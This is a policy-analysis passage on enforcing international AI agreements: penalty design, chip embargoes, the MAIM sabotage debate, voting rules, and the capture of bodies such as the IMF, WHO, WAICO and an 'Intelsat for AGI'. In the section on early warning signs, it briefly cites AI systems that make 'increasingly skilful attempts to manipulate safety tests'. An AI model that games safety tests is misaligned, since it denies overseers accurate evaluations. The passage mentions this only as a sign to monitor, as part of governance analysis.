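A very heavy penalty can keep honest states out of an agreement, because they might suffer it by mistake. Suppose that membership brings a state benefits worth 10 and that obeying the rules loses it 4. A secret breach avoids that loss and gains another 5, and staying out is worth nothing. The members impose a penalty F on 40% of cheaters and, wrongly, on 10% of honest members. Honest membership is worth 6 − 0.1F, and cheating is worth 15 − 0.4F.

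Honesty yields more than cheating when F is at least 30, but it yields more than staying out only when F is at most 60. This range depends on the quality of the evidence.

| Cheaters penalised | Honest members penalised | Lightest penalty that deters cheating | Heaviest penalty an honest state would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 30 | 60 |
| 70% | 10% | 15 | 60 |
| 40% | 5% | 26 | 120 |
| 25% | 15% | 90 | 40 |

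Better detection lets the members choose a lighter penalty. If the penalty is 15 instead of 30, an honest state expects to lose 1.5 to false sanctions instead of 3, so it has more reason to join. Fewer false sanctions lower the smallest penalty that deters cheating and raise the largest that honest states will accept. In the last row, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to deter cheating would also drive honest states away.

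Trade limits on outsiders also widen the range. If they made staying out worth −4, the upper limit in the first row would rise from 60 to 100. In the last row it would rise only to about 67, still well short of 90, so pressure to join can't make up for such poor evidence.

### Ending a penalty

A state will comply only if it expects compliance to end the penalty. In May 2018 the United States left the Iran deal and restored its own sanctions, although UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling for the general point that deterrence requires credible restraint towards those who cooperate as well as a credible threat against those who don't.

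That paper considers a speculative way for a powerful state to bind itself, in which some of its own AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure would automatically degrade if there were credible evidence of misconduct. The state could avoid this by building new systems without the mechanism, so building them would also trigger the loss. As with any remote shut-off, the difficulty is that the state that would suffer the loss also has the hardware.

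A simpler safeguard is to state the conditions for lifting a penalty when imposing it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Each listed country gets an action plan and comes off the list after a visit confirms that it has carried out the plan. Belfield would likewise let a state that had lost access to chips regain it by complying.

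### A ladder for unclear evidence

Most alarms won't prove a breach. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses:

1. Ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, organisation or staff more intensively.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, up to reading the code directly.
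4. In extreme cases, demand that some or all of the state's AI clusters switch off during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability.

The last step deals with a state that commits many small breaches, each too unclear to punish alone. If five independent incidents each have a 30% chance of being a real breach, there is an 83% chance that at least one is. A party that responded only to proven breaches would let such a state go unpunished.

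The ladder depends on cooperation from the suspect, who can use each step to gain time. A large training run may need only a month, and the suspect could easily fill that month with letters and meetings. Baker and colleagues respond that the parties can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and order a pause before they know whether the suspicion is correct. A pause is reversible, which makes a mistake less serious. At $2 an hour for each chip, switching off 10,000 chips for a week would cost about $3.4 million, which the accuser could pay if the alarm proved false. For a million chips, the bill would be about $340 million, and customers would also lose their services. A pause also has no effect on clusters that nobody has found.

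The parties could save more time by agreeing beforehand on what would trigger a response. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes early warning signs such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests. If the agreed signs showed that danger was growing faster than the safeguards, the parties would slow or stop specified kinds of development. Wagman thinks that even with imperfect verification, cheating can become detectable enough and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice. Her signs would still need exact definitions, or the two governments would argue over whether one had appeared.

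### Withholding chips

Belfield would punish a proven breach by stopping chip sales to the violator. His Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to states that don't accept international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set standards for regulating advanced AI and check whether each state met them. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the standards.

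Three conditions have to hold. The few places that dominate the supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) must act together. Chips must go out of date quickly, so that stockpiles don't protect a violator. And the most capable models must continue to need enormous computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training across scattered sites would weaken his case.

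Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, the penalty applies to outsiders as well as to members that cheat, so a state can't escape it by leaving the agreement. Belfield considers the objection that the penalty would encourage smuggling and the growth of rival chip industries. He replied in 2024 that existing export controls already encouraged both, that smuggling was fairly small, and that China was years if not decades from making such chips itself. Smuggling no longer looks small if Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power.

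He also concedes that states might resent being divided into those allowed to have the technology and those not. His reply to Chinese objections is that his agreement would give China a way to regain access, which the export controls do not. That argument has been weaker since Washington began approving sales to Chinese companies without asking for any safety rules in return. Those approvals also suggest that suppliers would find it hard to refuse a large customer.

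Even if all the suppliers keep enforcing the penalty, nobody could plausibly withhold chips from the United States, so the agreement would discipline buyers and leave the leading AI power to police itself. The penalty also works slowly, because a state that gets no new chips takes a year or two to lose most of its share of the world's computing power. The threat of this loss could deter a state from running a weak regulatory system for years, but the loss would come too late to stop a training run that takes a month.

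### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would try to disable a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait for a slow penalty to work. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would begin with espionage and then secretly degrade the rival's training runs. If that failed, it would launch open cyberattacks on the power or cooling of data centres, then bomb the centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

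They think such attacks are feasible because an advanced project needs huge data centres above ground. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the stand-off stable, rivals should make the steps of escalation clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Its historical examples include attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. In all of them, the attackers had much less to fear from sabotage in return.

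The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for a nuclear first strike to pay. Let V be the value of victory, π the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. The strike pays only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, victory must be worth more than 102 when π is one half, and more than 910 when π is one tenth. Fear of retaliation restrains both sides. The paper argues that no such restraint exists in a race to AGI, because the winner would be too dominant for the loser to retaliate. Any response therefore has to come before the project succeeds.

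Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as pre-emption, closer to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme than to nuclear retaliation. A state that relies on pre-emption must know when to strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line and that AI development has nothing similar. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states can observe one another's progress reliably enough.

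Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is AI that does AI research without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers approach this gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack, and that the last stage could be too fast for anyone to respond. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular, because a state is supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage but can't make a precise threat without them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work with vague red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down its power grid. The reply is fair on vagueness, but an attack on a power grid is obvious when it happens, while a research programme can cross a line without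 anyone outside noticing.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises what is probably a more serious problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and a state that defies it and is attacked loses much the same thing, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 and success would be worth 20. If sabotage does no harm beyond stopping the project, it must work more than 95% of the time to make trying unprofitable. MIRI doubts that sabotage could be that reliable. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and in war games that MIRI describes, mutual sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either.

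If sabotage worked 80% of the time, the attacker would have to add a penalty of at least 3.75 whenever the sabotage succeeded. The attacker would have to hit something other than the project to do this, which would bring the two sides closer to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts the same danger if developers learn to protect their systems from covert sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would remain.

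Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because it would make the rival spend money on defences and choose less dangerous methods. A rival that fortified its data centres and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions. They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race itself, and that an agreed escalation ladder reduces it. They may be right about a race without an agreement, but sabotage would be a poor penalty in a working agreement because it can destroy the inspections that the agreement depends on. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with UN inspectors, who could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was.

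Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage deters states no matter who would carry it out. But they want early attacks to signal that a state has crossed a line, and an anonymous fault in a cooling system doesn't do that. The victim may take it for an accident, or blame the wrong country and retaliate.

The idea has nevertheless moved closer to policy debate. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports on a paper in which Jacob Stokes, a former American official, lists sabotage, cyberattack and finally bombing as options if China is about to reach AGI first. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation but calls bombing the most dangerous choice.

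Critics of MAIM at RAND, an American research organisation, propose instead to make a rival's lead less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience, so that the United States could withstand the transition to AGI without having to win an all-out race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. In the repeated game, resilience lowers the value of a lead, which makes cheating less tempting without punishing anyone. It would help little if superintelligence could overwhelm any defence.

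### Spreading the power to intervene

A 2026 multi-state variant of MAIM would give an international body control of most of the computing power used for advanced AI. The body would first cut violators off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing power in general. Heavier penalties would require more votes. Separately, about 30% of the member states could together trigger a remote shut-off. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a data centre, even if one party had taken control of the body.

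In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) studies the choice of voting rule in such coalitions. A rule that makes retaliation easy is a more credible deterrent but raises the risk of escalation over a false alarm. He compares rules for a coalition of four as statisticians compare medical tests, by how often each leads to retaliation after a real attack and how often after a harmless incident.

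The same method can test the 30% rule. Suppose there are 20 members, each with a 50% chance of voting to intervene after a real breach and a 5% chance after a false alarm. If they decide independently, the rule's six-vote threshold would be met after 98% of real breaches and about 0.03% of false alarms, triggering a shut-off. A majority rule would respond to only 41% of real breaches.

The low threshold makes it hard for a violator's friends to protect it, as Syria's did. But it works this well only if members judge for themselves. Six allies that always voted together could shut off anyone's data centres whenever they liked, and a great power might need only five dependable client states to do the same. The variant's last resort doesn't remove that danger, because a state that objected to the shut-off could respond with missiles.

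## Recognising institutional capture by states and companies

Institutional capture can be harder to notice than hoarding or evasion. A seized data centre stops serving its foreign users, and a hidden training run uses chips and electricity. But a captured institution keeps meeting and publishing reports, and each of its decisions may follow the rules.

### Routes to control

Votes are the most visible route to capture. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* cites the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, who distinguish how a body distributes votes from how large a majority it requires. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, votes depend mainly on how much money each member has paid in. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block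 them alone.

Where each state has one vote, a powerful state has to win over the others. In October 2025 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened the charge's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions, and members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Oil exporters had their own reasons to want a delay, so the count doesn't show how many votes the threats changed. The United States doesn't always win at the IMO. In November 2026 the agency's council voted 24 to 6 to give its secretary-general a second term, with the United States among the six opposed, according to PortNews' *Panama's IMO chief wins 24-6 council vote for second term in London*. That ballot was closed, which protects small states from retaliation but also hides any deals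 they have made.

Donors can influence an institution without winning a vote if they choose what their money pays for. Voluntary contributions have long funded most of the World Health Organization's work, and donors reserve much of this money for particular programmes. A WHO official quoted in Anews' *WHO eyes deal on pandemic accord annex this week despite sticking points* (2026) described the result as "pockets of poverty", with some programmes overfunded and others short. Compulsory dues, which members decide together how to spend, could rise to 50–60% of the WHO's financing by 2031.

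Staff write the first drafts, and delegates tend to amend them rather than replace them. Every president of the World Bank has been American and every head of the IMF European, although neither organisation's founding treaty requires this. Whoever understands a technical problem best usually decides which questions the others discuss. In AI, the companies that build the models usually know most about them.

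A member's threat to leave works only if the others can't do without it. The WHO had raised 85% of its 2026–27 budget by April 2026 without any American contribution, though it had also cut jobs. An AI body would find it much harder to replace a member that had most of the world's computing power.

### Why weaker states accept it

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international bodies have formal rules, which give weaker states a real say in ordinary times, and informal rules, which let the leading state override the formal ones when it considers its vital interests at stake. Weaker states accept this because the body would be worth much less to them without the leading state. The leading state holds back because weaker states would leave if it intervened too often.

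An example with invented numbers shows how this bargain can hold or fail. Suppose each member gains 3 from the body in an ordinary year, and a state that stays out gets 1 every year. In a crisis year, the leading state loses 20 if it obeys the rules. If it overrides them, it still gains 3, but each weaker state loses 5. If one year in five brings a crisis, a leading state that always obeyed would average −1.6, so it would not join. If it can override the rules, it averages 3 and the weaker states average 1.4, so everyone stays. The weaker states do better outside once crises come in more than one year in four. At 30% of years, for example, they average only 0.6 and leave.

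This is a serious problem for AI because a government that believes it is racing for a decisive technology may treat almost every important decision as a crisis, and then the formal rules would rarely apply.

### Evidence from aid and loans

Researchers can seldom observe a powerful state applying pressure to an international body, but they can check whether the body treats countries useful to that state better than others. The UN Security Council provides a good test because ten of its fifteen seats are held by members elected for two-year terms, and a country's need for aid doesn't suddenly change when its term begins or ends.

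Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid countries received while serving on the Council with the aid they received in other years. American aid rose by 59% during their terms and UN aid by 8%. A typical developing country received an extra $16 million a year from the United States, and $45 million in years when the Council dealt with major events. Aid rose around the time of a country's election and fell when it left the Council, and this timing is hard to explain by need. The increase in UN aid came mainly through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, whose head had always been American.

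Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland applied the same test to the IMF and the World Bank. Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009) used data on 191 countries for 1951–2004 and found that elected Council members were more likely to have an IMF programme. Their companion study of 157 countries found that members also received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. Their *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examined 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries and found that Council members' loans had about 30% fewer conditions.

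These studies are persuasive because several institutions show the same pattern. But countries campaign for Council seats rather than receiving them at random, so the winners may differ from the losers. The studies also don't identify who asked for the favours, or show that the United States runs the IMF from day to day. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), Stone found that American influence reduced loan conditions only for countries that were important to Washington and vulnerable enough to ask for its help. In other cases the IMF's staff had wide discretion, as his theory predicts.

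An institution may favour a powerful state without being asked, which leaves no request to find. Clark and Dolan (2021), in *Pleasing the Principal*, found that the World Bank demanded fewer reforms from countries that voted with the United States at the UN. They found no sign that these countries had traded their votes for American intervention, and suggest that the Bank's staff designed programmes they expected the US government to like. A rule against governments instructing AI inspectors would not stop inspectors from doing the same, because no government would have instructed them.

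### The World Bank's altered ranking

The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. After staff reported irregularities internally in 2020, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in 2021 that staff had changed China's data in the edition published in October 2017, which raised the country from 85th place to 78th. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital at the time.

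According to WilmerHale, the pressure on staff came from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva denied wrongdoing. By then she led the IMF, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in her post. The investigators also found improper changes affecting Saudi Arabia in a later edition. The Bank stopped publishing the ranking.

This could happen without China controlling the Bank, because the Bank's leaders wanted something from China and a small change to an obscure indicator was an easy favour. An AI agency that rated countries' safety rules while asking them for chips or money would face the same temptation. Outsiders who saw only the Bank's published ranking had little chance of detecting the change. The case came to light because staff knew the original figures and were willing to report the difference.

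### Companies in government seats

Companies rarely have votes in intergovernmental bodies, but a government can put their employees in its delegation. InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, found in *Corporate Capture of the International Maritime Organization* that 31% of national delegations at a 2017 meeting of the IMO's environment committee included direct business interests.

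Some industry involvement in national delegations is reasonable, because delegates writing rules on ship engines need people who understand engines. It becomes a problem when a company decides the country's position. A company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' shipping registry and had long represented the country at the International Maritime Organization. In 2015 the country's foreign minister, whose islands are threatened by rising seas, came to London to argue for limits on shipping emissions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the company at first refused to give up its seat to him.

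Much standard-setting happens in private organisations where companies take part directly. Büthe and Mattli (2011), in *The New Global Rulers*, surveyed companies about how these standards are made. They found that the winners were often those that learned of a proposal early and could present a single national position, and that market size alone was not enough. European companies did well in product standards because each country had one recognised standards body, while American companies worked through many competing ones. In accounting, where the United States had a single strong standard-setter, the Americans did much better. Participants exert most of their influence when they choose the topic and write the first draft, so an outsider who counts votes at the final meeting will miss it.

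### AI standards and AI rules

The same thing has happened with facial recognition. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing standards for it at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. One draft covered the storage of facial features including race and skin colour. Chinese companies had made every submission on surveillance technology over three years, and the ITU had approved about half. ITU standards are voluntary, but many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt them as policy because they have few experts to write their own.

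This is weak evidence of capture, because the ITU had rejected or not yet approved half of the proposals, and rival companies could have submitted their own. It is better evidence that a body can end up serving one group because nobody else submits proposals.

The European evidence concerns the EU's AI Act, which is a regional law rather than an agreement between rivals. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied 55% of the 143 members of the committee writing technical standards for the Act, while civil society groups supplied 9%. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which it published that April with the German group LobbyControl, describes how officials drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Nearly a thousand people took part, but model developers also had their own workshops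 with the experts leading the drafting. In wider meetings, campaigners could do little more than submit questions and vote for one another's.

Changes to the code's text are better evidence of influence than access is. An early draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made this optional. Many developers would welcome that change, though the drafters may have thought other risks were more urgent. The final version, in July 2025, kept some demands that companies disliked, including outside evaluation in many cases, and Meta refused to sign it. Developers probably weakened the code, but they didn't control it.

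*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies gain such influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The experts feared that the outcome would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Interviews can show where informed people expect trouble, but not how often it occurs. In October 2025 the same two campaign groups put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Those figures cover all digital policy, and heavy spending does not guarantee that a company gets the policy it wants.

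### China's new AI organisation

Guey and colleagues gave the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) one point out of five in June 2026. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO now has a charter, a secretariat, a voting rule and a defined membership, so it would now score at least four.

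Formally, China has no special power. Each member has one vote in the Council, which tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. By August there were 38 founding states. Two-thirds of them, or 26, would make a quorum, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. If all 38 voted, any 13 could block one. China would need allies to pass or block a decision, which makes the rule fairer than the IMF's.

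The early stages are more worrying. The law professor Magliveras (2026) points out that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two make a quorum, and those two could decide anything they agreed on. If one abstained, the other could decide alone. The Council has yet to set its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and each member's dues, so two or three governments could do so before the rest join. Later members would need a two-thirds majority to change them.

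La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement in November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Russian site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it is unclear whether a third state has ratified.

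The funding rules also leave gaps. WAICO may take money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. Anna Sytnik, writing in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of receipts. It also has no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. Sytnik sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and China, so she is unlikely to be hostile to WAICO. China could pay for most of the work without breaking a rule, and outsiders might never learn its share.

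WAICO has no permanent body of independent experts, although it plans to coordinate technical standards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* points out that most members have limited technical capacity. If the secretariat can't judge a draft standard for itself, it will probably rely on Chinese experts. The agreement calls for regional balance in the secretariat and in the choice of chair but doesn't require the posts to rotate. Members must settle disputes by consultation, with no binding arbitration.

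Hosting the headquarters in Shanghai gives China some control over who can attend, because the host country issues the visas. The United States, which hosts the UN in New York, used this power in 2025 when it refused visas to Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas, who addressed the General Assembly by video.

China may gain more influence outside the Council. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes China's offer of some 5,000 training places, alongside capable models that anyone can download cheaply or free. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks Chinese norms might spread more through infrastructure and models than through official documents. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects members to carry China's approach, which emphasises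 state control of information, into more influential forums.

Neither prediction describes capture of WAICO itself. States may reasonably accept cheap models and useful training, and may agree with China about sovereignty. Blablová adds that WAICO could do some good by encouraging stricter safety testing of Chinese models. There is no evidence yet that China has diverted WAICO from its mandate, because the Council has made hardly any decisions to examine. Whether India joins may be a useful indicator. It has stayed out so far, but Sytnik thinks it could join if members gain real influence over decisions.

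### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's 40-member AI panel is better protected from any one government. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, its members serve in a personal capacity, and three UN offices reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it.

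The United States objected to the panel's existence, which its delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate. The list included two American nominations, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, so the objection was not about exclusion. Ukraine made a more specific criticism, saying that the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and abstained. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so a state that objected to one person had to abstain, reject all 40 or accept them all.

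Experts who serve in a personal capacity still answer to their employers, which would also be a concern with an expert from an AI company. Britain asked the panel to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. That would let outsiders check whether a conclusion changed between drafts and why.

Another weak point in the appointments is that all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so one secretary-general will propose the entire next panel. The Security Council nominates the secretary-general, and any of its five permanent members can veto a candidate. A government might find it easier to influence that choice than to influence 40 scientists.

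### Groupings led by the United States

Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, does not claim to be neutral. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that members could be excluded if they also join the competing Chinese system. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then WAICO, whose agreement allows members to belong to both. The warning is still a draft, and Sytnik says there is no established procedure for exclusion. Members therefore can't know exactly what would get them excluded or to whom they could appeal.

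This is pressure, but it is hard to call it capture. Capture diverts a body from a shared mandate, and the members of Pax Silica knew they were joining an American project. If the alliance began allocating chips under rules that promised equal treatment, favouring Washington's friends would be much closer to capture.

The international network of AI safety institutes has a shared purpose, which is to test advanced models. The United States launched the network and hosted its first meeting in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of its own institute, and in December the network removed it too. That suggests American influence over the agenda, but Britain had already removed the word from its own institute's name. A decline in joint testing of dangerous abilities would be stronger evidence of that influence.

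Membership rules can shape an agenda before anyone votes. Guey and colleagues scored eight Western-led AI bodies and texts from 0 to 2 on how much they emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Six scored 0 and none scored 2. Four of the eight admit members partly on the basis of shared values, so many of the countries that care most about the gap were not there when members set the priorities. Four of the paper's five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a different choice of principles might make the Western bodies look better. The scores measure only what official texts emphasise, not what the bodies do.

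### When influence becomes capture

A state that supplies half the chips for a shared project will expect more say than one that supplies none. If the members agreed to this openly, its extra votes are no more improper than America's at the IMF. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for capture. The regulator must repeatedly act against the public interest and in the industry's favour, and the industry's efforts must have caused this. For an international body, the test can use its mandate in place of the public interest.

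The United States' large voting share at the IMF meets none of these conditions, but softer loan terms for Security Council members meet the first, because a country's vote there has nothing to do with whether it can repay. The altered *Doing Business* data also served a member at the expense of the mandate, but investigators traced the pressure to the World Bank's own leaders. Under Carpenter and Moss's condition about intent, that case would not count as capture, and neither would any case where staff try to please a powerful member without being asked. For an AI agreement, it is safer to apply that condition only when deciding whom to punish, not when deciding whether a body needs repair.

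Outsiders can look for the following signs if the body publishes the records.

| Route | Record to examine | Sign of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Votes by state, with aid and chip licences | Benefits rise when a state joins the council and fall when it leaves |
| Money | Income by donor and by purpose | Inspections of a donor's rivals have ample funds, while inspections of the donor do not |
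| Staff | Previous and later employers of senior staff | Those who rule for one company or government often get jobs there |
| Expertise | Successive drafts and who proposed each change | One party's wording survives despite unanswered objections |
| Agenda | Dates of complaints and of the meetings that considered them | Complaints about one member wait much longer |
| Threat to leave | Public threats and later decisions | The body drops a finding soon after a threat, with no new evidence |

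A single sign of capture can have an innocent explanation, so a pattern is more convincing. Suppose a council receives twelve requests for inspections, six of them concerning its largest donor, and refuses only those six. If the donor made no difference, the chance that six refusals would fall on exactly those requests is 1 in 924. The donor's defenders could still argue that the six requests were unusually weak, and outsiders could test that argument only if the council had published the requests and its reasons for refusing them.

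## Designing institutions that resist capture

Proof of capture usually comes late. Researchers needed decades of records to show that countries on the UN Security Council get loans on easier terms, but an AI body might make its most important decisions in its first few years. Its founders therefore have to limit in advance what any one party can do with its votes, money or staff.

### Votes

Weighted voting lets a strong state join a body without letting many small states overrule it. To keep the strong state from deciding everything, the rules need a further condition, such as requiring some votes from other members. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a satellite consortium did this. The United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, and limits on new members' votes kept it above 50%. But fourteen kinds of important decision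 also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US always needed some European support for these decisions. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, were stricter. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped each governor's share of the votes at 40% and divided any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20, the United States therefore needed three allies to block a decision.

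Under the first set of rules, members made most decisions unanimously. That is weak evidence that the rules worked, because a unanimous vote doesn't show who gave way. The United States also accepted the loss of its majority and stayed, which is stronger evidence.

### The voting rules of "Intelsat for AGI"

In the AGI project that Forethought proposes, votes follow equity: 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders together, 10% for countries in good standing and 23% for sale. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself.

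Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the vote. The United States can block any of them because everyone else together has only 48%. To pass one, it needs another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders would bring it to 67%, a third of a point above the threshold, so without support from non-founders, almost any founder could block the decision.

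Without a second condition, the United States could also get the votes it needs from the countries in good standing and the buyers of the 23%, even if no other founder supported it. The condition in Forethought's summary is that two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, must also agree, so any four could block a decision. Unlocking the model's weights requires the same two-thirds.

These figures assume that every share carries a vote, but companies can buy shares and can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 67.5%. It would reach two-thirds by itself even if companies bought only 22 of the 23 points.

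Even without any companies, the same problem could arise on the first day. The project would sell the 23% in stages, and if unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes. During this period, members would probably choose the company that builds AGI and set the first limits on the model's behaviour.

It is also unclear whether anyone would cast the votes of countries in good standing, because those countries receive their shares without investing, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board. The table shows how much difference it makes which shares count.

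| Shares that carry votes | United States | Other eight founders | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 15% | 14.7% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 19.5% | None |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 22.4% | None |

In the last two rows, only the founders' rule would restrain the United States, and Forethought's draft treaty omits it. The draft requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, which include amendments, so the United States could rewrite the treaty alone.

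The draft also doesn't settle whether company-held shares are excluded from the vote total. If they were included but nobody could vote them, the other founders could together block any major decision, because the remaining 62% would fall short of two-thirds. Forethought calls the draft work in progress, and the omission of the founders' rule may be an oversight. A real treaty would need to include the rule and keep unsold and company-held shares in the total.

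The draft's list of major decisions omits the budget and senior appointments, so the United States could probably settle both alone, whereas the original Intelsat required allied votes on its budget. Forethought also doesn't specify who decides whether a question is major. At Intelsat, the chairman decided whether a question was substantive, and two-thirds of the governors, with one vote each, could overrule him.

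Enforcement is on the list, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. The obvious remedy is to bar parties from voting on their own cases. The UN Charter has a rule like this for some disputes before the Security Council, but members have largely ignored it.

### Money

The WHO's members are gradually raising their compulsory dues so that the organization depends less on a few donors. Dues made up 16% of the approved budget in 2020–21 (WHO, 2025) and 40% of the base budget for 2026–27 (Health Policy Watch, *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase As US Exit Squeezes Budget*).

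The improvement is smaller than it appears. Dues cover 40% of the base budget but only about 27% of the full $6.2 billion, which includes polio programmes and emergency appeals. The WHO had also cut its planned base budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the same dues would have covered only 32% of the original plan.

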